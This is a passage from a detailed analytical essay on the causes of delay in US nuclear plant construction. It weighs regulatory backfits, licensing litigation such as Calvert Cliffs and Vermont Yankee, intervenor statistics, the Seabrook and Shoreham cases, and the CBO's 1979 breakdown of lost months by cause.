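If eight changes arrive each year and each adds about 18 days, or 0.05 years, then rd is 0.4 and a six-year project takes ten years. The changes that arrive in the first six years add 2.4 years. Those that arrive during the extra 2.4 years add almost another year, and smaller additions bring the total to ten. If rd is 0.2, the project takes 7.5 years, and if rd is 0.6, it takes 15. With rd at 0.4, cutting one year from the original work saves 1.7 years overall, because fewer changes arrive before the project is finished.

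Real projects are less regular than this. Many changes cause no delay because they fall outside the critical path, and a crew can often make several changes in a room at once. But the same change takes longer when more of the plant is in place, so d rises as construction proceeds. The model applies equally to changes caused by new rules, owners' improvements and contractors' mistakes.

So construction times alone do not show how much delay the rules caused. A plant that took 132 months, the average for the early 1970s, could be a 79-month job with rd at 0.4 or a larger, more complicated 106-month job with rd at 0.2.

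The time added to construction can't be determined from the rules themselves either. A bulletin gives a deadline for the utility's report but doesn't estimate how many months the repairs will add. Every reactor faced the same regulatory guides in the same year, so researchers can't compare them with similar plants that didn't. Benson therefore left the guides out of his statistical analysis.

The closest measure for individual plants may be the number of amendments to the final safety analysis report. Benson found that these amendments increased from the late 1960s. Among reactors that entered the review in the same year, he found that those with one standard deviation more amendments had operating-license reviews about 29 percent longer. In a similar comparison, their total lead times were 15 percent longer. Rule changes could produce this pattern, but so could slow reviews, which leave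 more time for amendments. Some amendments also recorded changes that the owner had wanted.

It is also unclear which delays to attribute to safety rules. At Surry 1, the NRC demanded an inspection, which led to the repairs, but the builder had put supports in the wrong places. A survey could reasonably list the lost time under regulation or under poor workmanship.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from case studies and interviews that the regulatory process was not the main source of delay, though it found backfits hard to separate from other regulatory activity. It accepted that backfits had delayed some plants, especially after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, but said good management had reduced the effect at others. EPRI had attributed half of the delay to tightening requirements. The two studies may disagree partly because they classified cases like Surry 1 differently.

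### Whether the rules were justified

Komanoff argued that the rules addressed real problems. According to Cooper's summary of his book, regulators in the 1960s thought their standards were cautious and expected to relax some of them as reactors proved safe. Instead, control rods stuck, large pipes cracked, fuel leaked, and plants lost normal and emergency power in the same incident. When General Electric and Westinghouse reviewed their new designs, they discovered potentially large forces on containment structures and reactor supports.

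Komanoff's other argument was that as the industry grew, each reactor had to become safer to keep the national risk from rising. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a country with ten reactors can expect one such accident in 1,000 years, and a country with 200 can expect one in 50 years. To keep the national risk the same, regulators would have to make each reactor twenty times safer. AEC staff reasoned this way in the 1960s and early 1970s, and they also wanted faster and more reliable protection for larger reactors. This is a good argument for tightening the rules as the industry grew, but it doesn't establish that any particular rule was worth its cost.

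Critics in the industry told the Office of Technology Assessment that the NRC ordered changes haphazardly and that some made plants more complicated and possibly less safe. The criticism had some merit. Extra pipe restraints, for example, can increase the stress on a pipe as it heats up, and they can crowd a room so much that nobody can reach the equipment to inspect it. The office judged that most backfits had improved safety, but noted that nobody had comprehensively analyzed their overall effect. In a report on utility regulation in general, GAO found that regulators often could not assess the results of a requirement.

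After adjusting for reactor design, age and other conditions, Benson found that a 1 percent longer operating-license review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents once the reactor was running. He does not claim that the longer reviews caused the reduction. Most of the incidents were also minor, so the finding provides little evidence about the severe accidents that the most expensive rules were meant to prevent.

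People's views on nuclear power don't reliably predict whether they blame regulation for its high costs. The Breakthrough Institute's essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that, among progressives, supporters of nuclear power play down the cost of regulation while opponents stress it. Opponents can use high compliance costs as evidence that safe reactors are uneconomic, and supporters who want public trust have a reason to defend the regulator.

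The case for the anchor-bolt and fire rules is strong, because loose bolts and shared cable routes could have disabled the equipment needed in an emergency. The action plan is harder to defend as a whole, since the NRC ordered so many changes without ranking them. But even a rule that fixes a real defect can be needlessly expensive because it comes late. In a 1978 book that Cooper also discusses, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian put much of the blame for the late changes on the industry, which had rushed to sell reactors before testing them properly.

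### The backfit standard

A 1970 rule limited backfits, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the NRC had never formally invoked it. The agency made changes through bulletins, guides and informal meetings, and its reasons were often hard for outsiders to follow. In 1981 the NRC set up a committee to review requirements that applied to many plants.

A stricter rule followed in 1985. GAO wanted the NRC to impose new requirements only through a designated official, and only with a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in protection. GAO judged that the new rule and the accompanying management changes met this condition. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw the rule out because it did not make clear whether the NRC could consider cost when deciding what counted as adequate protection of the public.

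The NRC issued a clearer version of its backfit rule in 1988, and the court upheld this one in 1989. As quoted in the decision, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the rule says that a backfit must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify its direct and indirect costs. The NRC (1998) lists three exceptions. The most important covers changes needed for adequate protection, which the agency must require whatever they cost.

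A cost test of this kind depends on an accurate estimate of the benefit. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the available methods could not fully quantify improvements in safety, and that engineers would still have to use their judgment. The test also came too late for nearly all the reactors begun in the early 1970s, which utilities had finished or abandoned by 1988.

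## Court cases and contested licensing hearings

Opponents could delay a reactor by contesting the permit or license it needed, even when no safety rule had changed. They lost most of these contests, but one of the few they won changed how regulators reviewed every reactor in the country.

### Routes for opponents

Opponents usually began by intervening in the construction permit hearing, and they could try again at the operating license stage. If they lost, they could go to the agency's appeal board, then its commissioners, and then a federal appeals court. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a California Institute of Technology report, notes that construction continued during appeals unless opponents won a stay, and that stays were rare.

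Licensing boards could not normally reconsider the agency's regulations. An intervenor could argue that a plant would break the radiation limit, but had to wait for a separate rulemaking to argue that the limit was too lax. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) put the cost of fully contesting a permit in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a 1974 case against Duke Power, the Carolina Environmental Study Group had no lawyer and agreed to an expedited hearing without knowing that the agreement limited evidence to accepted fact. The group therefore could not present the journal articles on radiation it had collected.

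Federal law barred states from regulating nuclear safety, but they still controlled land, water and electricity prices. Opponents of California's Diablo Canyon plant could therefore also intervene before the State Lands Commission and the Public Utilities Commission (Benson 2019, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*). The plant opened about ten years late. Benson links the delay to the opposition, though engineers also had to strengthen the plant after geologists found a fault offshore.

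Referendums had little effect on reactors already under construction. In June 1976 Californians voted down an initiative to restrict nuclear power by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. California's legislature did ban new reactors, citing the cost of storing spent fuel because the state could not regulate safety. The ban exempted four reactors that utilities had already started. Benson doubts that it prevented many others, since orders were dwindling nationwide.

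### Calvert Cliffs

In the 1960s the AEC maintained that it could regulate radiation hazards but not other environmental damage, such as the effects of the warm water a plant discharges into a river. A federal appeals court agreed in 1969. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, removed this limit. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency had to write a detailed statement of the expected damage, the alternatives, and any resources the project would irreversibly commit, but the act did not specify which projects agencies should refuse.

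The AEC took eleven months to adopt rules for carrying this out. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged four parts of them:

- Licensing boards could ignore environmental questions that no party or staff member raised.
- Nobody could raise non-radiological questions in a hearing announced before March 4, 1971.
- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality, the board had to treat the matter as settled.
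- If a plant already had its construction permit, the AEC would study its environmental effects but would not consider changing the design until the operating license stage.

On July 23, 1971, the D.C. Circuit rejected all four in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The judges wrote that the AEC's reading of its duties "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC had cited a national power crisis, but the court held that delay and expense did not excuse an agency from the required procedures. The AEC had to weigh the costs and benefits of each plant itself. For plants under construction, it also had to seriously consider halting work during the review and altering parts already built. The court reasoned that once a plant is finished, changes cost so much that the agency will probably accept the environmental damage instead.

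The AEC did not appeal, and it was left with a large backlog. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, quotes the agency's 1973 industry report, which listed 60 environmental reviews waiting at the start of 1972, some of them for several reactors. By then the AEC had issued no construction permits or full-power licenses for about a year. The report described a 17-month halt in major licensing actions that ended in May 1972.

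The ruling can account for at most ten months of the seventeen-month halt, though Davis attributes all of it to the case. A seventeen-month halt ending in May 1972 would have begun at about the end of 1970, some seven months before the ruling. Those seven months came after the new act and the AEC's first attempt at rules, and the doubts about emergency cooling may also have slowed the agency. The halt was also not quite complete, since Cohen counts four construction permits in 1971.

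The lasting effect on new projects was smaller than the AEC and the architect-engineers had expected. They had thought environmental work would add two years to each project, but by 1973 the AEC had cut the average environmental review to less than ten months and could do much of it alongside the safety review.

According to Cohen, construction already under way on plants with recent permits could continue while the staff wrote the environmental impact statement, provided a hearing found that the work would not do excessive environmental damage. Montgomery and Quirk cite a trade magazine's estimate that 48 plants had suffered construction delays by October 1972, but they don't give the average delay. In April 1972 another court case led the AEC to stop letting utilities begin some work before their environmental reviews were finished. Limited work authorizations, introduced in 1974, allowed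 some of this early work again.

### Vermont Yankee

In 1976 the same appeals court went further in two cases. In one, about the Vermont Yankee reactor, it overturned a rule on the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and storing waste, mainly because it considered the agency's hearing procedures inadequate. In the other, it sent back the permit for two reactors at Midland, Michigan, partly because the environmental statement did not cover energy conservation as an alternative.

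The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both decisions in April 1978, with seven justices participating. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Rehnquist (1978) wrote that agencies may offer more procedures than the law requires, but judges may not force them to except in extremely rare circumstances. He was especially critical of the opponents in the Midland case, who submitted 119 environmental contentions and then did not appear at the hearings on them. The utility had applied for its permit in 1969. Rehnquist wrote that it "borders on the Kafkaesque" to undo the review seven years later because one advisory report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them.

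The decision prevented judges from adding further steps to licensing, but it left the requirement for an environmental statement in place. It came in the year that utilities ordered their last reactors, too late to do much for the plants of the early 1970s. The suit had not kept Vermont Yankee from opening. The reactor began commercial operation in 1972, four years before the appeals court ruled.

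In 1978 the Carter administration also sent Congress a licensing bill, which did not pass. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*, a new plant then took 10 to 12 years, and the bill's backers expected it to cut that by up to half. The bill would have approved sites in advance, encouraged standard designs and, where possible, kept hearings from delaying projects. Permit reviews averaged just over three years even for the 1970 applicants, whose reviews were unusually slow, so abolishing them would have saved at most about a third of the total time. Any further saving would have had to come from planning and construction.

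### What intervenors won and what they delayed

Cohen studied contested cases statistically, using the published decisions of the licensing boards, the appeal boards and the commission. Her sample had 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. She recorded who intervened in each case, which issues they raised and how the board resolved them. She found that all 41 permits issued from 1971 to 1974 had an intervenor, compared with 12 of the 20 issued in 1968.

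Well-funded intervenors with lawyers rarely got what they asked for. Boards rejected about a third of their issues outright and ruled that another third did not belong in a licensing case. Only four issues, or 4 percent, ended in a major concession. One was the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Another was a dispute over demand forecasts that delayed a reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York by a year. In the other two, the owners had to install cooling towers, the only major design changes intervenors won in the sample.

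Cohen then estimated how long each kind of issue held up a permit. Her model starts with a typical review time for the year of application and adds a fixed number of months for each issue raised:

months to permit = baseline + effect of application year + effects of the issues raised

| Issue | Added months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in an emergency, including core cooling and earthquakes | 18.3 | 5.8 |
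| Quality assurance, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Environmental statement and the need for power | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Safety in normal operation | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Conduct of the hearing | −1.0 | 3.7 |
| Cooling systems and other environmental design | −4.0 | 4.1 |

The bottom three effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Intervenors apparently did not cause much delay by disputing filing dates and evidence. The largest delays were associated with emergency safety issues, although boards ruled that every one of those issues was outside their authority. Cohen attributes this to the AEC's difficulty in deciding how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable when independent estimates of that risk differed by many orders of magnitude. If she is right, a law that removed more issues from hearings would not have saved much time, because the emergency safety issues were already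 excluded.

The 18-month delay may have other explanations. Cases that raised emergency safety nearly always raised several other issues too, so the figure may partly measure how hard people fought over a plant. Difficult sites may also have attracted more opposition and longer staff reviews. The estimated effects of the application year look unreliable as well. The model predicts 44 months for a 1973 application with only procedural disputes. When Cohen ran a similar model on applications from 1972 and 1973 alone, the comparable figure was 24 months. But the delay from emergency issues was about as large in that smaller sample, at 21.5 months.

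She also estimated that each extra month before the permit raised a plant's real cost by a little under 1 percent. A major intervenor added 12 months on average, which raised the cost by about 10 percent. Her introduction gives 10 percent as the upper limit, but her table puts the premium for emergency-safety cases at almost 16 percent. Neither figure is precise. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 20 percent for the 12-month delay, and most of the costs were owners' forecasts for unfinished plants.

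All these months came before the permit, so they added to total lead time but did not count as construction time. They could also expose a plant to newer rules.

### Changes that applied to every plant

Montgomery and Quirk, who drew on the same Caltech research project, compared contested and uncontested permit reviews directly.

| Year of application | Uncontested cases | Average months | Contested cases | Average months |
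|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 7 | 8.7 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 1967 | 10 | 13.7 | 11 | 13.0 |
| 1968 | 5 | 16.0 | 4 | 31.3 |
| 1969 | 1 | 41.0 | 8 | 25.0 |
| 1970 | 3 | 28.3 | 9 | 40.8 |

The average review took 27 months longer for 1970 applications than for 1966 applications. Uncontested reviews lengthened by about 20 months, so intervention in individual cases cannot explain most of the increase. This comparison is rough because only three of the 1970 cases were uncontested.

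Some of the increase came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1966 the staff and the advisory committee could finish an entire uncontested case in ten months or less. By 1970 they needed a year and a half or more to get an application ready for a hearing, and that was before they had to do environmental or antitrust reviews. Opponents may have added somewhat to this preparation time, because the staff prepared answers to questions that an intervenor might ask.

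For the years after 1970, Montgomery and Quirk give more weight to "generic" changes, which intervenors won for the whole industry. Small municipal utilities had intervened in the 1960s to demand antitrust hearings, and in 1970 Congress made an antitrust review compulsory for every new plant. The Calvert Cliffs ruling made environmental review compulsory too. Montgomery and Quirk also count stricter safety standards as generic changes, and conclude that these changes were the main cause of rising costs after 1970, followed by shortages.

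An uncontested 1970 application in the table still had to wait for an environmental statement, so part of its 28 months came from a lawsuit over a different plant. A comparison of contested and uncontested cases misses that effect. The conclusion about costs rests on a historical narrative, because Montgomery and Quirk judged the samples too small and the plants too different for a statistical test. They also count safety rules as a success for intervenors, although regulators had their own reasons for many of those rules, such as the cable fire at Browns Ferry.

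### State politics

If local opposition slowed construction, plants should have taken longer in states where opponents had more political support. Benson tested this with about 110 American nuclear plants and 116 coal plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, adjusting for size, start date, income and several other differences. In states where policy was one standard deviation more liberal, nuclear plants cost about 21 percent more, excluding interest, and took about 8 percent longer to build, which is less than nine months on a nine-year project. He found no statistically significant relationship for coal plants.

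The evidence that coal plants were affected less is weak. The estimated effect on coal construction time was 4 percent, and the nuclear and coal estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could easily be equal. Three other measures (citizens' ideology, a 1973 opinion survey and the number of environmental groups) had no significant relationship with nuclear construction time, although the first two were significantly related to cost. Benson also had no direct measure of opposition to any particular plant. Liberal states may have differed in other ways that mattered more to nuclear plants than to coal plants, such as the supply of specialized labor.

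### Seabrook and Shoreham

Two plants in the Northeast became the best-known examples of delays caused by opponents. Their dates show how long each spent waiting for permission and how long it took to build.

| Stage | Seabrook 1 (months) | Shoreham (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Application to construction permit | 36 | 59 |
| Permit to physical completion | about 120 | about 140 |
| Completion to full-power license | about 44 | about 52 |

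Public Service Company of New Hampshire applied in July 1973 to build two reactors at Seabrook, near the Massachusetts border, and received a construction permit in July 1976. The longest legal fight was over the cooling system's effect on marine life. After a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the design, the NRC's appeal board suspended the permit, and work stopped for about six months in 1977. The EPA later approved the design, but a court sent that approval back for further review, which stopped work again for about three weeks in 1978. The two stops took up about seven of the 120 months of construction. The company also ran short of cash and halted work for part of 1984, when it gave up on the second reactor.

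Seabrook's first reactor was essentially complete by July 1986. Rules adopted after Three Mile Island required an evacuation plan for everyone within about ten miles, and part of that zone was in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit a plan after the Chernobyl accident. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could judge a plan written by the utility instead. The utility went bankrupt in January 1988 with the reactor still idle, and Seabrook did not receive its full-power license until March 1990.

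At Shoreham, on Long Island, much more of the delay came at the beginning. Long Island Lighting applied in May 1968 and received its permit in April 1973, after local opponents had contested the plant in more than two years of hearings. According to Montgomery and Quirk, the average for 1968 applicants was 27 months, 32 months less than Shoreham took. The utility caused some of the delay by enlarging the reactor from about 540 to 820 megawatts during the review. The estimated cost rose from $159 per kilowatt at the start of 1968 to $377 at the start of 1973, before the permit, and to $849 two years later.

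Construction then took until about the end of 1984. Changing requirements, rework, poor productivity and defective emergency generators all contributed to the delay. Lawsuits did not stop the work for long. In 1985 the state utility commission found that mismanagement had wasted about $1.4 billion.

In 1983, Suffolk County decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Starting in 1985, the utility ran the reactor briefly at low power. By the time the NRC granted a full-power license in April 1989, the utility had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

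### Typical plants and the worst cases

Contested hearings probably delayed the start of construction at a typical plant by five months to a year. Five months is Keller's difference between contested and uncontested reviews, and a year is Cohen's average for a major intervenor. Plants caught in the backlog after the Calvert Cliffs decision may have been delayed by up to ten more months. Together, these delays could explain a large part of the two-year increase in the length of permit reviews.

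Court cases and contested licensing hearings explain very little of the three-and-a-half-year growth in construction time. Orders to halt construction were rare, and work usually continued during appeals. Opponents may have lengthened construction indirectly by pressing for stricter rules, but nobody has measured how much later those rules would have come without that pressure.

In the worst cases, opposition delayed plants by years. Seabrook lost about 51 of the 200 months between its application and full-power license, or a quarter, if we count its two legal stoppages and its wait after completion. Shoreham lost up to 84 of 251 months, or a third, if we count all the excess time in its permit review. Without those delays, Seabrook would still have taken more than nine years to build and Shoreham more than eleven.

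Opponents could also stop a plant altogether, which a count of months of delay leaves out. The Bailly reactor was to stand beside a park on the Indiana shore of Lake Michigan. Courts issued stays after a long and bitter permit hearing, and the owner cancelled the reactor in 1981 with little of it built.

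## What utilities and agencies gave as causes of delay

In the 1970s several federal agencies asked utilities why their power plants were late, or worked out the reasons from the utilities' filings. Utilities mostly blamed labor and equipment for delays to plants they had just finished, but blamed weak demand and a shortage of money for delays to plants they had barely begun. Regulation usually ranked lower, but its true share is hard to determine because of how the agencies counted.

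### Surveys of finished plants

The Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate sales of electricity, sent utilities questionnaires about new generating units of more than 300 megawatts. *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction* (Messing, 1978) adds up the answers for units that entered service between 1967 and early 1976. Messing worked for the Environmental Policy Institute, an advocacy group in Washington.

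| Type of problem | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors (late, faulty or failed equipment) | 154 | 37% |
| Labor (strikes, shortages, low productivity) | 142 | 34% |
| Regulation (changed requirements, slow permits) | 51 | 12% |
| Utility (changed plans, lack of money) | 38 | 9% |
| Lawsuits, weather and unspecified | 34 | 8% |

These figures count how often utilities mentioned a problem, regardless of how long the delay lasted. They also combine nuclear plants with coal plants, which were far more numerous. In 1971, three nuclear units entered service, compared with 27 that burned fossil fuels. Yet delays to the three nuclear units totaled 48,000 megawatt-months (megawatts multiplied by months late), compared with 36,000 for the fossil-fuel units.

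Regulation ranks higher in lists limited to nuclear plants. Montgomery and Quirk reproduce one from a March 1970 trade magazine. It listed 28 plants delayed by labor trouble, 25 by licensing, 21 by late pressure vessels and 16 by public opposition. In the commission's surveys for 1967 to 1971, regulation accounted for only 8 of 137 mentions. The gap may be partly because the magazine could include plants still waiting for permits, while the commission asked only about units entering service.

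Regulation's share also rose and fell sharply. It was 6 percent of mentions for 1967 to 1971, then 26 percent in the surveys the commission published in 1973 and 1974, when utilities cited changed requirements at least as often as any other cause. In 1975 it fell to 7 percent, and equipment problems made up half the mentions. Messing's totals leave out the last nine months of 1976, which the commission had only summarized. In the final quarter of that year, utilities cited regulation 21 times and equipment 15 times. Including the nine months raises regulation's overall share from 12 to 15 percent. Messing concluded that changing requirements had not been a major cause of delay, which is reasonable for the decade as a whole but doubtful for some of the years.

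In November 1973, AEC commissioner William Doub discussed the commission's figures, in months, for delays at nuclear reactors due to start up that year.

| Cause | Units affected | Plant-months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor labor productivity | 16 | 84 |
| Late delivery of equipment | 9 | 68 |
| Regulatory changes | 8 | 23 |
| Construction strikes | 5 | 18 |
| Labor shortages | 5 | 18 |
| Equipment failures | 6 | 15 |
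| Rescheduling | 1 | 12 |
| Legal challenges | 4 | 9 |
| Bad weather | 1 | 9 |
| Factory strikes | 4 | 5 |

Regulatory changes affected almost as many units as late equipment did, but caused a third as many months of delay. They account for 9 percent of the lost time, compared with 46 percent for the three kinds of labor problem. Doub remarked that doubling or tripling the regulatory figure would do little to close the gap. If it were tripled, it would match the figure for late equipment but still be well below the one for labor.

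Doub's agency was the regulator, but the figures came from utilities, which had little reason to protect the agency and some reason to protect themselves. Messing pointed out that a utility filling in a questionnaire is more likely to report unproductive workers than unproductive managers. Most reactors due in 1973 also dated from the late 1960s and were well advanced before regulators issued most of their detailed guidance. The AEC had given a similar account of that generation of reactors in its 1969 industry report. In a passage quoted by the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the AEC said 11 plants were running 2 to 13 months late, mainly because builders lacked nuclear experience and could not find skilled workers.

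### Plants that utilities postponed

Surveys of finished plants leave out the projects that owners had put off. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order and had cancelled nine, according to an AEC report quoted in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019). The AEC blamed inflation, which had made it harder for utilities to raise money, and an unexpected drop in demand for electricity.

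In July 1975 the Federal Energy Administration interviewed 72 utilities about 230 generating units, many of them coal or nuclear. Its administrator described the results to a Senate subcommittee (Zarb 1975, *Statement of Frank G. Zarb*). The main causes of delay the utilities gave were financing, uncertain demand and regulatory processes required by law. They seldom mentioned labor or equipment, the two leading causes in the Federal Power Commission's surveys.

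The two agencies were asking about plants at different stages. Trouble selling bonds can delay a plant by two years while it is still mostly in planning, but construction strikes can't delay it yet. Zarb expected labor and equipment problems to multiply if the economy changed. His staff also checked some of the utilities' complaints with those they blamed, for example by calling the Environmental Protection Agency about a rule that a utility had cited. But they did all this in about a month, and the testimony does not break down the delay by cause.

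Answers also depended on whom the researchers asked. *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions* reports a survey of senior managers at utilities with about two-thirds of the country's nuclear commitments. The managers said their utilities had cancelled or deferred reactors because of financial constraints, slower growth in demand, unfavorable state governments, and delay or unpredictability in licensing and construction. For *Delays in Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Rad (1979) interviewed 49 design and construction staff at five organizations. They stressed coordination, equipment availability, the lead time between design and construction, and the handling of design changes.

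The managers' fourth reason makes it harder to count delays by cause. If a utility defers a reactor because it expects trouble with licensing, a researcher may record the delay as the owner's decision, even though the regulator contributed to that decision.

Congress's auditors at GAO listed causes of delay but did not measure them. In his 1977 review, Keller wrote that financing, management ability, deliveries, labor, weather and new safety requirements significantly affected construction time. He also found six recent cases in which state rather than federal requirements had kept a utility from starting earlier. The NRC replied that licensing was not the dominant factor, and that financing, lower forecasts of demand and construction problems explained most of the recent delay. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), published after the Three Mile Island accident, gives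 five main reasons: slower growth in demand, financing, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems.

### How the Congressional Budget Office divided up the delay

The most systematic attempt to assign months to causes was the CBO study published in March 1979. In it, Ehrlich treated a reactor as a product that needs labor, materials, management, money and government approval. Whenever an owner postponed the fuel-loading date, Ehrlich asked which of these had been missing. He relied on short explanations in the NRC's status report for August 1977, and telephoned the utility or the NRC when an explanation was unclear. The table divides the average slippage of 26 months for the 84 active reactors in the NRC report among the causes he found.

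| Cause | Average months per reactor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Financing | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, including courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labor | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC was responsible for at most 173 of the 2,189 months lost, which is 8 percent of the total, or about two months per reactor. Most of the other government delay came from courts and voters. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, and Union Electric then postponed its two Callaway reactors because it could not finance them as planned. The unexplained months come from ten older reactors that had fallen behind schedule before the NRC began collecting reasons for delays in 1974. Even if the NRC had caused all the unexplained months,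 its share would be only 17 percent.

The averages are less helpful for explaining why finished plants took so long, because these reactors were only 27 percent complete on average. Ehrlich therefore compared three groups of six reactors at different stages.

| Average months of delay | 1% complete | About 30% complete | About 97% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and financing | 20.0 | 19.7 | 3.4 |
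| Project management, labor and materials | 2.0 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Government | 7.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Total | 29.7 | 19.7 | 45.0 |

Among the nearly finished reactors, management, labor and materials caused half of all the delay and almost three-quarters of the explained delay. Demand and financing caused 8 percent. Groups of six are too small for precise estimates, and the youngest group's average of 7.7 months of government delay came entirely from one reactor that lost 46 months to a state referendum. But the pattern fits the surveys, in which utilities blamed labor and equipment for delays at finished plants and financing for delays at postponed ones. Demand had a large share in the full sample mostly because many of the reactors were at an early stage when the economy weakened.

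### Delays before the permit

Ehrlich studied licensing separately, using the NRC's histories of the 24 projects whose permit reviews had overrun their target by an average of ten months. The government was the main source of these delays, as one would expect in a process for getting its approval.

Technical questions delayed the most projects. Changes to the basic reactor design, including emergency cooling, delayed eight projects. Questions about geology and earthquakes delayed seven, and questions about containing radiation delayed six. Public participation delayed six, and slow paperwork or data delayed five. Only one project was late because the utility had reconsidered its need for power. A project could be counted under more than one cause.

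Ehrlich estimated that technical issues and public participation each added about six months. Their sum exceeds the ten-month average overrun partly because the two often overlapped. It is unclear whether his figure for public participation is an average over all 24 projects or only the six it affected. If it covers only those six, public participation added about a month and a half per project when averaged over all 24.

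Owners could also lengthen a permit review. Reactors whose applications the NRC accepted in 1971 waited an average of 42 months for a permit. The owner of four of them, at the Harris site in North Carolina, postponed them when demand slackened, and their permits took 76 months. The other eight averaged 24.5 months. Treating the 42-month average as the regulator's review time would therefore overstate it by about 70 percent.

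### When causes overlap

Two problems can delay a plant at the same time. The owner of the Catawba reactors in South Carolina postponed them for lack of money, but according to Ehrlich, the NRC's review of their emergency cooling design would have delayed them anyway.

Suppose a utility pauses a plant for 12 months because demand is weak, and during the pause its engineers spend 10 months redesigning pipe supports to meet a new rule. A researcher would probably record 12 months of delay from demand and none from regulation. But if demand had been strong, the redesign would still have delayed the plant by 10 months, so the utility would have saved only two. Removing only the new rule would have saved no time, and saving all 12 months would have required both strong demand and stable rules. Shares like Ehrlich's therefore can't show how much time a utility would save if one cause disappeared.

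Motives also make it hard to assign a cause to a delay. The NRC contended that the utility building Waterford 3 in Louisiana had prolonged its own safety review in the hope of better terms in an antitrust dispute. CBO's director told a House subcommittee that, according to some people in the industry, utilities overdesigned reactors to head off challenges from the NRC or the public (Rivlin 1978, *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin*). If an overdesigned part later caused trouble, CBO would count the delay as mismanagement, even though fear of regulators had led to the overdesign.

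Ehrlich acknowledged that uncertainty about regulation might have contributed to financing delays, and that unstable design criteria might have made materials late. He thought the effect on financing was small. Most of the financing delays came in late 1974 and early 1975, when capital was scarce across the economy. Between September and November 1974, utilities postponed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites for financial reasons. New York's utility regulator had also found that investors priced a utility's securities the same whether it used coal or nuclear fuel.

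The timing is good evidence that the capital shortage triggered the delays. The New York finding is weaker evidence, because a utility could borrow on normal terms and still hesitate to spend the money on a reactor whose design might change.

Regrouping Ehrlich's figures shows how much the classification matters. If regulatory uncertainty caused all the financing and materials delays, the NRC's share rises from 8 to 31 percent. If it also caused all the project-management delays, the share reaches 49 percent, close to the 50 percent that EPRI attributed to tightening requirements. EPRI studied a different set of plants and handled deliberate pauses separately, so the two results need not agree. But getting EPRI's figure from CBO's data requires blaming the NRC for nearly everything except weak demand, strikes, poor productivity and the actions of courts and voters. That is hard to believe,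 given that capital was scarce in 1974 and many builders were new to nuclear work.

### Delay measured against a target

Ehrlich measured every construction delay as slippage from the target date the owner announced when it received its permit. He assumed this date allowed the minimum feasible construction time. If a utility planned on six years instead of five because it expected the NRC to change the rules, the extra year would not count as delay. CBO's method therefore cannot show how much of the 16-month rise in planned construction times came from regulation, larger reactors or ordinary caution.

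Rivlin tried to explain the whole increase in total lead time, which she put at four years over the previous decade. She attributed 6 to 12 months of it to environmental regulation and larger reactors, and the other 36 to 42 months to delays, a third of which regulatory reform could address. By her figures, government regulation and public participation caused between a quarter and a half of the increase, depending on how much of the first 6 to 12 months was due to larger reactors. Her calculation treats all the delays as new, but reactors begun in 1966–67 had also missed their planned dates, by 39 months on average. Only the growth in delays can help explain why later plants took longer.

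The CBO data also end in August 1977, before the requirements that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's final share of the delay was probably larger than 8 percent as a result, but nobody repeated the analysis once the reactors were complete.

### What licensing reform could have saved

CBO did the study to help Congress judge the Carter administration's licensing bill. Ehrlich estimated what each part of it would save.

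| Proposal | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Standard designs | Up to 12 months of licensing, and 6 of construction if manufacturers stocked standard parts |
| Approval of sites in advance | 6 to 12 months |
| No compulsory review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 2 to 3 months |
| Construction permit and operating license issued together | Negligible |
| Whole bill, fully carried out | 18 to 24 months |

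The time saved by shortening each review cannot simply be added together, because many of the reviews ran at the same time. If the safety and environmental reviews run side by side and each take 20 months, shortening only one to 10 months saves no time overall.

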